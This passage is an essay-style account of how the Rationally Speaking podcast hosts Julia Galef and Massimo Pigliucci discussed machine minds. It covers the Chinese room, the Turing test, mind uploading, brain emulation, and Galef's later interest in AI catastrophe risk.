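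Once computation includes slide rules, it is hard to say what doesn't compute. The episode also discussed this problem, since a theory in which everything computes explains nothing about minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* frames the problem as how to distinguish a calculator from a rock. As a rock warms in the sun, it passes through a series of states, and someone could label these as the steps of adding 2 and 3. The usual answer is that a calculator would also have given the right result for 4 and 7, while the rock would have warmed in the same way whatever the sum.

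Galef asked whether the computational theory could be falsified. The question bore on Pigliucci's argument, made three months earlier, that the computational "theory" was a philosophical account and not a scientific theory. The answer depends on the version. Evidence that the brain relies on continuous quantities would count against the classical, digital theory. The broader claim that the brain computes somehow is much harder to falsify, so it tells us less. It is hard to think of any observation that would disprove the claim that the right computation is enough for consciousness.

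### The Chinese room

The best-known argument against the computational theory is a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Someone who knows only English sits in a room with a book of instructions for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes, follows the instructions and passes out other shapes, which are excellent answers. To those outside, someone in the room seems to understand Chinese, but the person inside understands none of it.

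Searle concludes that computers, which also handle symbols by rules, cannot understand language just by running a program. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the argument depends on the claims that brains cause minds and that syntax (rules about the shapes of symbols) isn't enough for semantics (what the symbols mean). Searle was arguing against "strong AI", his term for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really would have a mind. A machine could match people at every task and still not have a mind in his sense.

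Galef replied that no single part of a brain understands anything either. Chinese speakers understand Chinese even though none of their neurons do. The person in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the instructions and the notes, so their ignorance doesn't show that the system lacks understanding. Searle answered such replies by imagining that the person memorises the whole book of instructions and works outdoors. Nothing else is then left in the system, he argued, and the person still doesn't understand Chinese. But someone who had memorised the book would in effect be running a second system, which could answer questions about Chinese poetry that its host couldn't even read. Galef could fairly say that the host's ignorance doesn't show that this second system lacks understanding.

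O'Brien drew on Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who had criticised the thought experiment for decades. Dennett thinks it persuades people by having them imagine something far too simple. A modern language model gives an idea of the scale. One with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, does roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word it produces. A person doing one operation a second without sleep would need

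200,000,000,000 ÷ 31,600,000 ≈ 6,300 years

for each of them. Intuitions about a person with a rule book are a poor guide to such a process. This doesn't prove that the room understands, since a slow and enormous process might still be an empty one, but it does make the intuition a weak basis for saying that no computer ever could.

Pigliucci was more sympathetic to Searle and took the thought experiment to show that something was wrong with functionalism. He also insisted on distinguishing between computation, intelligence, understanding and consciousness. A pocket calculator computes, but few people would call it intelligent. A chess program is intelligent about chess, but that doesn't settle whether it understands what a game is or feels anything when it loses. The distinction addresses the complaint about his debate with Yudkowsky, but it also limits what his own arguments can show. Searle's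 room concerns understanding and the comparison with photosynthesis concerns consciousness, so neither gives a reason to expect that machines will fail at any particular task.

### What a forecast needs

Galef said in the episode that forecasting how machine intelligence will affect the world requires only a view about intelligence, whereas uploading also requires that consciousness can exist in a new material. If a machine designs a working drug, the drug works whether or not the machine is conscious.

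This undercuts much of what Pigliucci said against the Singularity in his debate with Yudkowsky. It also fits what has happened since, as machines have solved famous problems in mathematics while people still disagree about whether such machines experience anything. The distinction between ability and experience applies even to uploading. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy in which copied brains do nearly all the work. Most of his forecasts would hold if the copies felt nothing, and only the people who hoped to survive as copies would have lost what they wanted.

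The question of machine consciousness is not completely separate from forecasting what machines will do. Consciousness might help animals do something that no unconscious system does as well, in which case it would affect what machines can achieve. Beliefs about machine consciousness could also matter, for instance by leading people to give machines legal rights, but a forecaster can study those beliefs without knowing whether they are true.

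The hosts returned to machine consciousness in July 2014, after press reports that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. *About That Turing Test Win* (Weaver, 2014) recounts that the University of Reading announced the result on June 8. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its odd English and gaps in knowledge, and it convinced 33% of the judges. When Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has, it guessed three. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, he also points out that Turing predicted machines would fool people 30% of the time by 2000, but never made that figure a pass mark.

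In episode 113 Galef and Pigliucci examined Goostman and the Turing test as a standard for consciousness. According to the Rationally Speaking Podcast listing, they also debated what it would mean for an AI to be conscious and how anyone could tell. Turing did not offer the test as a standard for consciousness. In his 1950 paper he granted that consciousness was mysterious but, in a view close to Galef's distinction, thought that nobody had to solve the mystery to find out whether a machine could do well in the test.

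Much better programs have since confirmed it. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute conversations with a person and a program side by side. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, the judges picked it over the real person as the human 73% of the time. Few took this as proof that GPT-4.5 was conscious. It had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal about feelings, so it would talk like a person whether or not it was conscious.

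Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, the subject of episode 59 in April 2012, also requires that simulated people be conscious. If civilisations run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, simulated people will greatly outnumber the rest. If there were 99 simulated histories for every original one, all with the same population, 99% of people would be simulated, and each of us should expect to be one of them. The guest, David Kyle Johnson, put the chance that we live in a computer simulation at roughly 20%, according to the Rationally Speaking Podcast listing, and thought this might help explain why a good God allows evil.

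Bostrom states that he is assuming substrate independence. Without it, simulated people have no experiences, so anyone who does have experiences can conclude that they are not simulated, however many simulations there are. Pigliucci's doubts about uploading are therefore also doubts about Bostrom's argument.

### Whether the upload would be you

O'Brien concluded in episode 95 that uploading is possible in principle, but only onto something much like a brain, not a standard digital computer. The neuroscientist Christof Koch has reached a similar view by different reasoning. According to the blog post *Michael Graziano on mind uploading* (2019), he holds that copying a brain's information processing without its physical causal structure would produce no consciousness. The post itself treats the obstacles as engineering problems. An ordinary computer might run a conscious emulation very slowly,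 but reaching normal speed might require hardware that works in parallel, as the brain does.

Even a conscious upload might not be the same person as the original. A commenter on the 2011 post asked Pigliucci to imagine trustworthy aliens who offer to scan him, destroy his body painlessly and rebuild it on their ship. Pigliucci called this suicide followed by the creation of a copy. He said he valued his continuity in space and time, and would take the spaceship instead. The commenter replied that a gap of a millisecond would hardly matter to someone who came out of it young again.

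The 2014 chapter applies the same reasoning to uploading. If a scan leaves the original brain intact, nearly everyone agrees that the upload is a copy and that the original person still exists. Destroying the brain afterwards changes nothing about the upload, so it can't turn the copy into the original. This is a strong argument against scanning and destroying a brain, but as Danaher notes, Chalmers had already made it. Chalmers placed his hopes in gradual replacement, which Pigliucci did not address.

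Suppose surgeons replace 1% of a man's brain each month with artificial parts that do the same job. After one month he is surely still the same man. If he remains the same man from each month to the next, he is the same man after a hundred months, when nothing biological is left in his brain. Chalmers argues similarly that it would be strange for consciousness to vanish suddenly when one more neuron is replaced, or to fade slowly while the man, still thinking clearly, kept insisting that his experience was as vivid as ever.

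Small steps can add up. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but the heap eventually disappears. Pigliucci could also say that the man's insistence is worthless as evidence, because the new parts would make him say the same thing whatever he felt. But this kind of replacement preserves the continuity Pigliucci said he cared about, so he needed a separate argument against it.

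Wang, in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, gives an argument against surviving as an upload that would cover every method. On this view, consciousness depends on energy-using processes in one particular physical system and ends when that system does. If the upload is not conscious, surviving as one is worthless, and if it is conscious, the consciousness belongs to the upload and not to the original person. The claim that the consciousness belongs only to the upload is convincing for a scan. For gradual replacement, it assumes what it needs to prove, since living brains also replace most of their molecules over time and nobody thinks that people die as a result.

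### What a working emulation would show

Whole-brain emulation means mapping a brain's neurons and connections in enough detail to run a working model of it. The roundworm *C. elegans* is the obvious place to start because it has only 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published their wiring diagram in 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded. The signals did not travel as expected from the wiring diagram, partly because some neurons communicate by releasing chemicals outside the mapped connections. This supports Pigliucci's warning that the chemistry might matter, at least for emulations built from wiring alone.

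A simulation of the fruit fly's brain, however, reproduced much of what its feeding circuit does while leaving out nearly all the chemistry. In 2024 a consortium published the wiring of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues, in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), turned this map into a simulation with very simple model neurons. They activated the simulated cells that detect sugar, noted which others fired, and correctly predicted which neurons in real flies respond to tastes and are needed to start feeding. But feeding is a simple behaviour, and the model does not learn or account for changes in the fly's mood or hunger.

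Mammals are much harder. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections, along with activity recordings from about 75,000 of its neurons. A human brain has more than a million times that volume. Later the same year, researchers used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex with 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections. They built it from general data on cell types and wiring, so it represented a typical mouse cortex rather than any one animal's. An upload would need the particular connections that hold one person's memories, and nobody had come close to reading those from a human brain.

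A working emulation of a person would settle several of the questions from episode 95. It would show that digital computation is enough for human intelligence, whatever kind of computation the brain uses. Researchers could also remove details of the emulated brain one by one to learn which ones matter for behaviour. If a very detailed emulation kept failing, that would be some evidence that the brain does something a digital computer cannot imitate, though a mistake in the scan would usually be the more likely explanation.

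Building a faithful emulation of a person would not settle whether the emulation was conscious. If the person says "I am conscious", the copy will say so too, because it reproduces whatever brain processes lead to the words. Galef could take this as a reason to believe the copy, since the same processes lead people to say it. Pigliucci could answer that a perfect simulation of a leaf also reproduces every step of photosynthesis but makes no sugar. Better theories of consciousness in humans might make one of these answers more plausible, but anyone deciding whether to give up a living brain for an upload would have to rely on such a theory without being able to check it beforehand.

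## What the two hosts said about AI after 2015

Galef and Pigliucci recorded their last joint episode live at the 2015 Northeast Conference on Science and Skepticism. According to Play Podcasts, they discussed subjects on which they had changed their minds. Galef then ran the podcast alone, while Pigliucci wrote mostly about Stoicism.

AI remained a minor subject on the podcast. Going by the descriptions on Play Podcasts, none of the 50 episodes between July 2016 and July 2018 was about it. AI was more prominent in Galef's other work, because she had joined organisations whose staff and donors worried about superintelligent machines.

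### Galef's work outside the podcast

In 2012, while she was still co-hosting with Pigliucci, Galef co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. CFAR grew out of the Singularity Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky had co-founded. The institute used "Singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion, not Kurzweil's version. Galef was CFAR's president until 2016. In December 2016, Anna Salamon, another co-founder, announced that CFAR would focus on helping people think about AI safety.

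By 2017 Galef was working part-time for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that treated AI as one of its main concerns and committed $30 million to OpenAI that year. She also became an adviser to OpenAI. The biography from her publisher, Penguin Random House, lists no dates or duties for that position, so the role is weak evidence about her opinions. People have advised AI companies out of excitement about the technology or fear of it.

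In *Julia Galef on making humanity more rational, what EA does wrong*, Wiblin (2017) interviewed Galef about the Open Philanthropy project on behalf of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. She was looking for questions that well-informed people disagree on and whose answers affect how anyone should try to improve the world. Her first example was whether superintelligent AI is coming soon and how likely it is to turn out well. She also mentioned mass incarceration and San Francisco's housing crisis. She invited experts with opposing views to dinner, along with influential non-experts from technology, finance, government and the media.

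At these dinners she looked for cruxes. A crux is a belief that someone's opinion depends on. For instance, a man might think it fine to eat animals only because he believes they can't suffer. CFAR taught a technique called double crux, in which two people who disagree search for a single belief that is a crux for both. Galef told Wiblin that they rarely find one.

One of Galef's dinners was about whether technology companies' hold on people's attention is a serious threat, and the guests found three or four partial cruxes. Galef doubted the data connecting apps with depression and anxiety, and said solid research would make her much more worried. She and another guest also disagreed about what counts as harm, which more data would not have resolved. She thought people who knew an app's effects and chose to keep using it were not being hurt, while he thought technology had corrupted people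 too much for that choice to show they were unharmed.

The method would have helped in the 2010 debate on transhumanism. Pigliucci wanted money to go to famine before ageing, partly because he did not expect treatments for ageing to work. If the hosts had identified that forecast as a crux, they could have focused on their disagreement about the prospects of the research and spent less time on whether famine matters, since they agreed that it does.

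Galef had not decided by 2017 that AI was the most urgent problem. When Wiblin asked what might change her career direction, she said she might switch to working on a single global catastrophic risk if she came to think it "imminent and likely", which she evidently didn't yet think of AI or any other risk. In the meantime, she wanted about a hundred influential people to hear the best arguments on both sides of the dozen most important issues.

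### AI and catastrophe on the podcast

In April 2019, Galef devoted an episode of Rationally Speaking to AI, *Misconceptions about China and artificial intelligence*. Her guest, Helen Toner, was director of strategy at a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and national security. Toner later joined OpenAI's board and in 2023 voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman.

Many of Galef's questions tested claims that were popular in Washington. She asked how significant it was that China published more deep learning papers than the United States. Toner thought it had some significance, but complained that some counts seemed to identify Chinese papers by the authors' surnames, which would include many American citizens. Galef also raised the argument that data is like oil, and that China's large population and weak privacy rules give it a natural advantage. Toner replied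 that a system needs the right kind of data, and that the United States was far ahead in satellite images, for example.

Galef and Toner also discussed why Chinese researchers seemed uninterested in the risks of AI. In about five long conversations with Toner, professors in China tended to say that AI would be a good tool and that they hadn't thought about risks. Toner wondered whether people in China learn early not to hold strong opinions about society, though the professors might also have been wary of a foreigner. Galef suggested more simply that the Western discussion of AI risk, which Elon Musk had amplified, had not reached China. Toner doubted this because Western researchers had held views on AI's social effects before that discussion spread, even if they dismissed superintelligence and worried about jobs.

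In her most revealing question, Galef said that the American government had not been very "agent-y" in anticipating the importance of AI, meaning that it had failed to plan ahead. She took for granted that AI was important enough for governments to be preparing already, whereas in 2010 she had claimed only that nothing known ruled out the transhumanists' goals. She also asked whether Toner's centre cared more about existing systems, such as drones and deepfakes, or about general superintelligence. Toner answered that it worked mainly on what policymakers needed, which usually concerned existing systems.

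In the same year Galef talked with the journalist Kelsey Piper about, among other things, why people disagree about AI risk. Her last episode on the subject was Rationally Speaking's *Humanity on the precipice* (2021), with the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord studies existential catastrophes, which would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In *The Precipice* (2020) he estimated a 1 in 6 chance of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years. He put the chance of one caused by AI that humans fail to control at 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 1,000 for climate change. He and Galef discussed which risks people overrate or underrate and how anyone can estimate such probabilities.

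They also referred to an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman that preventing catastrophe makes sense even for people who care only about those alive today. Suppose that the American government will pay $4 million to save one life. Saving 330 million Americans is then worth about $1,300 trillion. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 6, cutting that chance by a hundredth of its size is worth

$1,300 trillion × 1/6 × 1/100 ≈ $2.2 trillion.

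This is a serious reply to Pigliucci's view that speculative projects should wait until the world has dealt with famine, but it depends on the 1 in 6 estimate. If the true chance were 1 in 6,000, the same reduction would be worth $2.2 billion, much less than governments already spend on the poor. Galef had discussed the extreme version of this problem in August 2017 with the philosopher Amanda Askell, who later worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. They asked whether people should round a very small probability of something terrible down to zero. Ord's estimate for AI is far too high to round down to zero, so anyone who dismisses the risk has to dispute the estimate.

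The newest episode listed in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Rationally Speaking Podcast* is about giving cash to the poor and dates from December 23, 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT eleven months later, so Galef never questioned a guest on the podcast about the systems that made AI an everyday topic.

### What carried over from the early episodes

If Galef took anything from her years with Pigliucci, it was most likely his concern about forecasting. In 2010 he had used futurists' poor record as evidence against their whole enterprise. In October 2016 she discussed nearly the same objection with Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, when they considered whether there is any point in speculating about the far future when people forecast so badly. She may have remembered Pigliucci's argument, but it is a common one, and she had recommended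 Tetlock's research on forecasting to listeners before Pigliucci attacked Kurzweil's predicted dates.

After 2015, Galef began to ask for probabilities. Her book *The Scout Mindset* (2021) is about wanting to see things as they are. It does not focus on AI, but it includes a method that works well on forecasts of technology. She adapted the method from Douglas Hubbard, a writer on measurement whom she had interviewed in 2017, and illustrated it with self-driving cars. The method compares two bets with the same prize. One pays if the forecast comes true, and the other pays if you draw the only grey ball from a box of four. If you would rather draw a ball, you think the forecast is less than 25% likely. If you would rather bet on the forecast once the box holds ten balls, you think it is more than 10% likely. You keep changing the number of balls until you don't care which bet you take.

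The method measures how confident someone is but can't show whether that confidence is justified. It still improves on Galef's 2010 position, because "not impossible" covers everything from one chance in a billion to near certainty. Tetlock is a more likely source of this change than Pigliucci, because Tetlock's research depended on experts giving numbers.

Galef also continued to separate intelligence from consciousness. In 2013 she had said that forecasting the effects of machine intelligence doesn't require a view about whether machines are conscious. She later asked when AI would arrive, how it might turn out and what governments were doing, and none of these questions depends on whether a machine feels anything. She discussed consciousness elsewhere, such as in a May 2016 episode on whether fish feel pain. But nearly everyone who works on AI risk, including Yudkowsky, separates intelligence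 from consciousness, so her doing so is poor evidence that the podcast influenced her.

Galef's early worry about cryonics has little in common with her later interest in catastrophe beyond pessimism. In 2010 she feared waking up in a bad future. Ord is mostly concerned with extinction, which for someone deciding about cryonics is just one more way for revival to fail.

Galef was more consistent in looking for the best case on each side. In 2010 she had complained that scientists rarely rebutted cryonics properly, and her post on transhumanism criticised Michael Sandel's objections to enhancement. She later had Sandel on the podcast. In February 2021 she asked another guest, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, to help her understand why she and Sandel disagreed about consensual cannibalism. Two weeks later she discussed life extension with Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform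 Ethereum, who defended research on it against critics.

Galef told Wiblin that the sceptics' conference in New York was "sort of like my roots" and the origin of the podcast. But she thought sceptics mostly defend a scientific consensus against misinformation and fraud, while her dinners were about questions that have no consensus. Pigliucci's attack on Kurzweil belonged to the older tradition, in which the critic's task is to identify a crank. That approach works for astrology but less well for superintelligence, because someone can be a crank about flowering plants and transistors and still be roughly right about when machines will match people.

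A rival explanation is that Galef's views on AI came from her friends. In 2013, a year after she helped found CFAR, she already described futurists and computer scientists as her circle. She had come to the 2010 debate sympathetic to transhumanism and with an argument from Bostrom. In 2017 she attributed her career largely to opportunities she would not have had without her network of friends. All this explains her opinions and choice of subjects better than five years of arguing with Pigliucci does.

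Galef could have learned even her caution from people in her own circle. She told Wiblin that they sometimes put too much trust in explicit reasoning when its conclusion feels wrong. She was talking about ethics, such as breaking a promise because a calculation favours it, but the same caution would apply to Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion. Pigliucci shared this distrust, yet the example Galef praised was a blog post by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher from inside the circle. Pigliucci probably gave her practice in defending her views more than he changed them.

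### Pigliucci since the podcast

Pigliucci still discusses uploading, though it is no longer central to his work. In an 80-minute interview with Singularity Weblog, he talked about consciousness, uploading, the technological Singularity, Stoic ethics and why technology is not enough. By then he had published *How to Be a Stoic* (2017), in which he recommends Stoicism, a philosophy that treats death as natural and character as the only unqualified good. A Stoic may prefer health and a long life but doesn't need them to live well.

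This gives Pigliucci a reason to be indifferent to immortality that he lacked in 2010. He didn't object to living to 200 then, and a Stoic needn't either, so he doesn't have to take back what he said. He also needn't side with Kass and Hurlbut, because someone can accept death when it comes without opposing medicine that delays it.

In 2025 Pigliucci debated uploading with the computer scientist and AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, the neuroscientist Nadine Dijkstra and Anders Sandberg. Sandberg and Bostrom had written the paper on enhancement and evolution that Galef used in episode 17. In its announcement, *Consciousness in the clouds*, HowTheLightGetsIn asked whether uploading is "implausible tech marketing nonsense" or something to pursue at all costs, and whether silicon could never replicate a mind because thought and consciousness are unobservable.

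That last suggestion goes further than Pigliucci's 2014 chapter, which left open, as a question for experiment, whether artificial neurons could do the work of living ones. It is also a bad argument, because even if nobody can observe consciousness from outside, an upload might still have it. The announcement cited a survey in which most specialists thought AI unlikely to become conscious soon. The survey is only indirectly relevant to uploading, because an upload would copy a brain that was already conscious, whereas engineers design an AI from scratch.

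The debate also covered how close companies like Neuralink are to uploading a mind, according to the chapter list in Institute of Art and Ideas' *Should we upload our consciousness to machines?*. Neuralink, which Musk co-founded, makes an implant that lets paralysed people control a computer. The version it first put into patients has 1,024 electrodes, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so there is one electrode for every

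86,000,000,000 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 84 million neurons.

An upload would also need a map of the connections between those neurons, which the implant doesn't provide. Pigliucci's complaint that enthusiasts talk as if uploading were nearly ready is still fair, even if one rejects his philosophy.

The debate also covered cybersecurity. An upload would depend on whoever controlled the computer, and a thief who copied the file could run the person inside it for as long as he liked. The uploaded person might have no way to leave, which is a more definite version of what had made Galef hesitate about cryonics.
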